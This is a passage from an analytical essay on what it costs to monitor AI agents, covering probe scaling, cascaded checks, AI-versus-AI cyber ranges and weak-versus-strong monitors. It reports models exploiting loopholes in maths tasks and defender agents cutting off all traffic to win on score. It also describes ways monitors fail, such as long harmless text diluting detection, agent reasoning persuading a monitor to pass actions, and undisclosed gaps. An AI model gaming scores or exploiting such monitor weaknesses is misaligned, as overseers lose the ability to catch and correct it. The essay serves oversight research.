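If the budget doubles along with traffic, the company has $4,000 a day left over, because training costs the same as before. Ten times as many attacks would add only about 80 alarms, or $80 a day.

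The limit on each check, K × b × a, was tight because the defender had to spread its compute advantage K over every action. If it uses the whole budget on alarms instead, each investigation gets K × b × a / e, which is K × b / e times the compute used in the attempt. When a monitor catches most attacks, b / e is close to the share of alarms that are real. With one real alarm in 1,112, a thousandfold advantage gives the defender roughly as much compute for each investigation as the attacker used in the attempt. At that rate, halving the false alarms would help the defender nearly as much as doubling its budget. If half the alarms were real, the defender could use more than 500 times as much compute as the attacker (own arithmetic).

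### What training buys

Training avoids this dilution because every check benefits from all of F. It can also be cheap. *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (2025) trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other, so that the second learns to refuse. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the default run takes 48 GPU-hours on H800 chips, which costs $144 at an assumed $3 an hour. After training, the defended model runs without an extra model or search. In tests on three model sizes, attacks still succeeded about 10% of the time, so a defender would want a monitor as well.

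A developer has to repeat the one-time spending for each new model or kind of harm, and can't tell in advance how many labelled examples a new probe will need. To make that number predictable, Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 models from five families, using between 32 and a million labels each. Their test examples came in pairs that differed only in the words that made one of them harmful or false.

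They measured error as 1 − AUROC, so a perfect probe scores 0 and guessing scores 0.5. For one family, Qwen2.5, and the task of telling true statements from false ones, the error with unlimited labels follows

floor = 0.15 × G^−0.22

where G is the size of the watched model in billions of parameters. With D labels, the error is

floor + (0.5 − floor) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D × √G)

By this formula, a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 24,000 labels to get 95% of the way from guessing to its floor, and one on a 72-billion-parameter model needs about 7,600. At an invented price of $1 a label, the labels for the smaller model's probe cost $24,000. Spread over four months of traffic at the company above, that is 0.002 cents per action. A firm whose agents take only 100,000 actions in that time would pay 24 cents per action, more than ten times what the work costs (own arithmetic). Small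 operators will presumably have to buy monitors that someone else trained.

More labels can't reduce the error below the floor. The fit is also approximate. When Wu and Wei predicted a larger model's probe error from smaller models, the prediction was within 0.02 of the actual error in 72% of cases.

A developer can also spend training compute on making the agent easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues that developers should explicitly train models to keep their written reasoning useful to a monitor. It warns that training a model to reason briefly can remove information the monitor needs. Shorter reasoning reduces the compute each action uses, but the developer may have to spend some of that savings on a stronger monitor.

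### What a longer investigation buys

A defender with $100 to spend investigating an alarm doesn't necessarily learn more than one with $5. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested language-model agents on two sets of security tasks under spending caps. In one set, the agents tried to break into practice systems. In the other, they investigated two recorded incidents, a defaced website and a ransomware infection, by searching the logs and answering questions.

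More money helped the attackers. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of the break-in challenges with a spending cap of $0.80 per challenge and 86.4% with a cap of $2.10. When the same model investigated incidents, doubling its cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%. Running GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort instead of its normal setting added about $8 to the cost of the whole set of questions and raised its score by less than half a percentage point.

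Choosing a better investigator made a much bigger difference. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% for $28.80, about half the cost of GPT-5.5, and needed far fewer searches. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that defence depends more on disciplined searching than on the amount of reasoning.

The result for raised caps is weaker than it looks, because most successful models finished well below their caps, so raising them made little difference. The incident data has also been public since 2017, and some models could answer many questions without the logs. Still, if returns flatten after a few dollars, a defender with money to spare should lower the monitor's threshold and investigate more alarms. In the example above, $10,000 could pay for 10,000 investigations at $1 each or 100,000 at ten cents each.

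### Correcting tests that pit AI against AI

Researchers have started to test an attacking AI against a defending AI on a practice network. Every session in such a test contains an attack, but in real use the defender must also spend compute monitoring harmless sessions. A test that gives both sides equal compute therefore makes the defender look stronger than it would be in real use.

Suppose each side spends x compute per session in the test, and real use has H harmless sessions for every attacked one. To defend as well as it did in the test, the defender has to spend (H + 1) × x per attack. A defender with K times the attacker's compute can spend only K × x / (H + 1) per session.

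Suppose a test gives the attacker and the defender $10 each for a session, but in practice only about one session in 10,000 contains an attack. A defender with a thousand times the attacker's money could then spend only $1 on each session, a tenth of what it had in the test. Its result at $10 is weak evidence of how well it will do in practice, and a fairer test would give it $1.

A cascade can remove most of this correction. The last two rows of the table assume a first check that costs one cent per session and always escalates the attacked session to the $10 defence.

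| How the defender works | Its spending per attack | Compute advantage it needs |
|---|---|---|
| As in the test, with no harmless sessions | $10 | 1 |
| $10 defence on every session | $100,000 | 10,000 |
| Cascade that escalates 1% of harmless sessions | $1,110 | 111 |
| Cascade that escalates 50% of harmless sessions | $50,100 | 5,010 |

(All figures are own arithmetic, with invented inputs.)

With the 1% cascade, the defender with a thousandfold advantage could spend almost $100 on each escalated session, ten times as much as in the test. But the cheap check will miss some attacks. If it escalates 90% of attacks, a defence that won 80% of its test sessions would win 72% in use.

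### Two tests on practice networks

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 an hour to break into a network of 30 machines and collect planted files called flags. Claude took 20 of the 30 flags when the network was undefended. A single defending agent with administrator access to every machine protected all 30 flags for $1.31. Thirty defenders, one per machine, also protected them all, for $63 in total. Running all year, the single agent would cost about $11,500 and the thirty defenders about $552,000 (own arithmetic).

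The cheap defence might not need to run all year, because much of its work only had to be done once. On a smaller network, the same kind of agent secured all six machines within three minutes. Securing machines also protects the network against later attacks, and harmless traffic doesn't add to the cost.

However, the defenders on the larger network succeeded by blocking almost all connections, which left every server unreachable. The score counted only flags, so they lost no points for shutting out honest users. A company would notice the outage within minutes. Tests without harmless traffic can therefore overstate a defender's performance, even when the defender uses a realistic amount of compute.

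*BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harmless traffic adds to the cost of monitoring. Its practice network produced 234,000 tokens of logs a second. Sending all of them to Claude Opus 4.7 would cost $37 million a year, or about $70 a minute. Monitoring only during a ten-minute attack would cost about $700, which a research group could afford. Monitoring all year, with one real attack a month, would cost about $3 million per attack (own arithmetic).

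The annual cost fell to about $2,000, an 18,000-fold reduction, when ordinary software searched the logs first, grouped events by the account responsible, and gave the model a short summary every minute. The defence also worked better. When GPT-4o mini read the raw logs, it proposed 469 responses, of which only 3.8% were correct and 313 would have disconnected the defender's own machine. With the summaries, it proposed four responses in seven minutes, all correct, and contained the attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 20 times as much per call but did no better on raw logs. It proposed isolating a machine in all 20 samples and was wrong every time. A larger budget alone would not have fixed the raw-log design, because even Opus 4.7 read 3.7 times too slowly to keep up with the logs.

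This saving depends on the software passing on the right signs. In one attack with stolen credentials, the early evidence looked like routine traffic between servers. Fixed rules that acted only on clear signs lost all five target files. The full system saved all five because it also passed ambiguous signs to the language model, which could weigh them together. The first stage, which uses little compute, has to pass on some ambiguous signs, and the summary has to stay short enough for a model that uses much more compute to read.

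Boboila and colleagues also deducted at most a fifth of the score for needless disruption. Their attacker retried when something failed but didn't study the defender and adapt to it.

### Whether monitors must grow with agents

So far, m has been the fixed cost of a monitor that works. If agents keep getting better at harmful work that looks innocent, a defender may need a stronger monitor for each new generation of agents.

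*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models oversight as a contest between two players with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The odds of winning depend only on the difference between the ratings. On the usual scale, an overseer 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9% (own arithmetic). Ratings rise with general ability but level off once a player has mastered the task. A monitor of fixed strength therefore falls further behind as the agents it watches improve, until their ratings level off. Engels fitted the model to games such as Mafia and Debate, which are very different from reading an agent's commands, so the shape of the curve is more useful than any number from it.

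*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It used monitors with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters to read the reasoning of models that had learned to exploit loopholes in maths tasks. Larger monitors did better, but the 72-billion-parameter monitor did only slightly better than the 14-billion one. Cheating by stronger models was harder to catch, apparently because their reasoning was better written. This suggests that an operator would have to strengthen its monitors as agents improve, and would gain less from each increase in monitor size.

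Other results suggest that many misses have little to do with how capable the monitor is. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models on a judgement that a 20-line program can make perfectly. All nine fell well short, and the more capable models did not appear to do better, though the sample was small. Telling seven of the models what to compare raised their average accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%.

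Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, tried something similar with real agent transcripts. They tested six cheap monitors, all much weaker than the Opus 4.6 agent being watched, on 1,037 attacks that people and AI had refined to avoid suspicion. Ordinary software added notes to each transcript that linked steps touching the same file, marked security-sensitive commands, and pointed out effects that the user's task didn't allow. With little extra compute, all six monitors became better at ranking attacks above harmless work, and five caught more attacks at a 5% false-positive rate.

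With the notes, the monitors caught about a quarter of the attacks they had previously missed. They noticed far more of the harmful steps, but they often accepted the agent's innocent explanation or gave the step too low a score. A stronger monitor might make fewer of these mistakes. The attacks had been refined against monitors without notes, and an attacker who knew about the notes could try to work around them.

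A probe reads the watched model's own activations, so it improves as that model grows. In Wu and Wei's tests on true and false statements, the error fell from 0.18 for a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters to 0.056 for one with 72 billion. Each doubling in size cut the error by about 14%. At that rate, halving the error takes a model 24 times as large (own arithmetic). In other model families, the reduction ranged from 7% to 24% per doubling. The probe needs negligible compute at every size, so this is the only kind of monitor that improves with the agent at almost no extra compute. But the models in these tests were reading text that other people had written, and were not trying to hide anything.

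### A weaker monitor or an equal one

Anthropic and OpenAI have made opposite choices about how strong a monitor to use. Anthropic's April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says that Claude Opus 4.6 monitored the company's internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably stronger model. Anthropic considered the gap between the two larger than the gap between its earlier releases. According to Diario TI (2026), Anthropic's August report still described the monitors as weaker than the models they watch.

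Anthropic thinks its monitor catches most kinds of attack, with some known gaps. It says the system depends to a significant extent on "security by obscurity", meaning that the agent doesn't know about those gaps. When asked to guess the system's main weaknesses, Mythos Preview didn't name them. That is fair evidence about one model, but the next one may guess better.

It also tested whether the same monitor does better if it reasons before it answers, which costs more compute per check.

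| Test | Flagged without reasoning | Flagged with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 69 successful covert tasks on Linux systems | 70% | 93% |
| Hard monitoring benchmark, 20 transcripts | 90% | 87% |
| Same benchmark, after 200,000 tokens of harmless text | 68% | 63% |
| Same, with another 200,000 harmless tokens at the end | 5% | 32% |
| Best attack strategy a human tester found | about 0% | about 0% |
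| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

Reasoning helped a great deal in some tests and not at all in others, and the small differences on 20 transcripts could easily be chance. Reasoning also tripled the share of ordinary traffic that the monitor flagged, which adds 7,000 alerts per million checks for the next stage to handle (own arithmetic). More reasoning did nothing to stop the attack strategy in the fifth row, which came from a METR employee.

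Long transcripts weakened the monitor even though the attacks in them stayed the same. As agents take on longer tasks, a monitor may have to improve to remain as effective. Anthropic notes that the test with harmless text on both sides of the attack is less realistic, because its system checks a transcript repeatedly as the agent works.

OpenAI took the more expensive option. The monitor it described in March 2026 ran on its most powerful model at the time, at high reasoning effort, so the agents being monitored should not have been much more capable than the monitor. A model might not report a copy of itself, or might share its blind spots. OpenAI reduces that risk by having other models, including older ones, read the same sessions, which adds to the cost.

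Neither company has published a test that compares a weak and a strong monitor on the same attacks by the same agent and gives the cost of each. OpenAI's comparison of its GPT-5.6 monitors comes closest, but it doesn't include detection rates, so it can't show whether the more expensive monitor catches more attacks.

The monitor's input may matter more than either choice. According to Diario TI, METR found that the monitor in an incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 flagged about 1% of the agent's actions when it could read the agent's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't. The agent's justification apparently led the monitor to pass actions it would otherwise have flagged. Running the monitor a second time without the reasoning would less than double the cost and might have helped more than using a stronger model.

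### Falling prices

Monitoring may stay expensive even though language models get cheaper every year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined benchmark results with archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. They found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer.

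A price cut that applies equally to the agent and the monitor does not change the monitoring overhead as a percentage of the agent's cost. It also makes the attacker's tokens cheaper, so the attacker can make more attempts for the same money.

The overhead falls only if the defender can keep using a monitor of the same strength while the agent improves. The table assumes that agent costs triple each year and that the price of fixed performance falls to a fifth of its level the year before, which is the slower of Gundlach and colleagues' rates.

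| | Agent's cost per action | Monitor of fixed strength | Overhead | Monitor that keeps pace | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 cents | 0.2 cents | 10% | 0.2 cents | 10% |
| After one year | 6 cents | 0.04 cents | 0.7% | 0.6 cents | 10% |
| After two years | 18 cents | 0.008 cents | 0.04% | 1.8 cents | 10% |

(All figures are own arithmetic. They treat the cost of running a benchmark as a guide to the cost of an action.)

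After two years, checking a million actions costs $80 with the fixed monitor and $18,000 with the one that keeps pace. Few other assumptions in the debate over monitoring costs make as much difference as whether the monitor keeps pace.

The fixed monitor's price may not keep falling that fast. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of reaching the highest scores on a set of science questions fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7. A monitor near the frontier today will be far behind it in two years, and its price will probably be falling more slowly by then.

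Part of the price decline also comes from competition between sellers, which doesn't help a developer that runs its own models, and part comes from better chips, which reduce the cost of agent and monitor equally. That leaves better algorithms, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates contribute a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.8. If the agent's computation per action stayed the same, a monitoring overhead of 20% would fall to about 6% in a year, or to between 3% and 13% across that interval (own arithmetic). These figures hold only if last year's monitor is good enough for this year's agent.

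### The missing measurement

Developers could test old monitors on new agents to see whether monitors of fixed strength still work as agents improve. For each new agent, a developer would find the monitor that uses the least compute while catching 90% of planted attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and publish that monitor's compute as a share of the agent's. If the share falls from one generation to the next, monitors of fixed strength still work, and monitoring every action will take a steadily smaller share of compute. If the share stays level or rises, the defender has to spend compute on a better monitor every time it deploys a better agent.

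The test wouldn't need to be large. With 200 attacks, a measured recall of 90% is accurate to within about four percentage points, and 100,000 harmless actions would produce about 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the false-positive rate to within about a fifth of its value (own arithmetic). The attacks would have to come from people who know how the monitor works, and each new generation of agents would need new attacks that make full use of its abilities. Anthropic could start by running Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, both of which it already uses as monitors, on the same transcripts.
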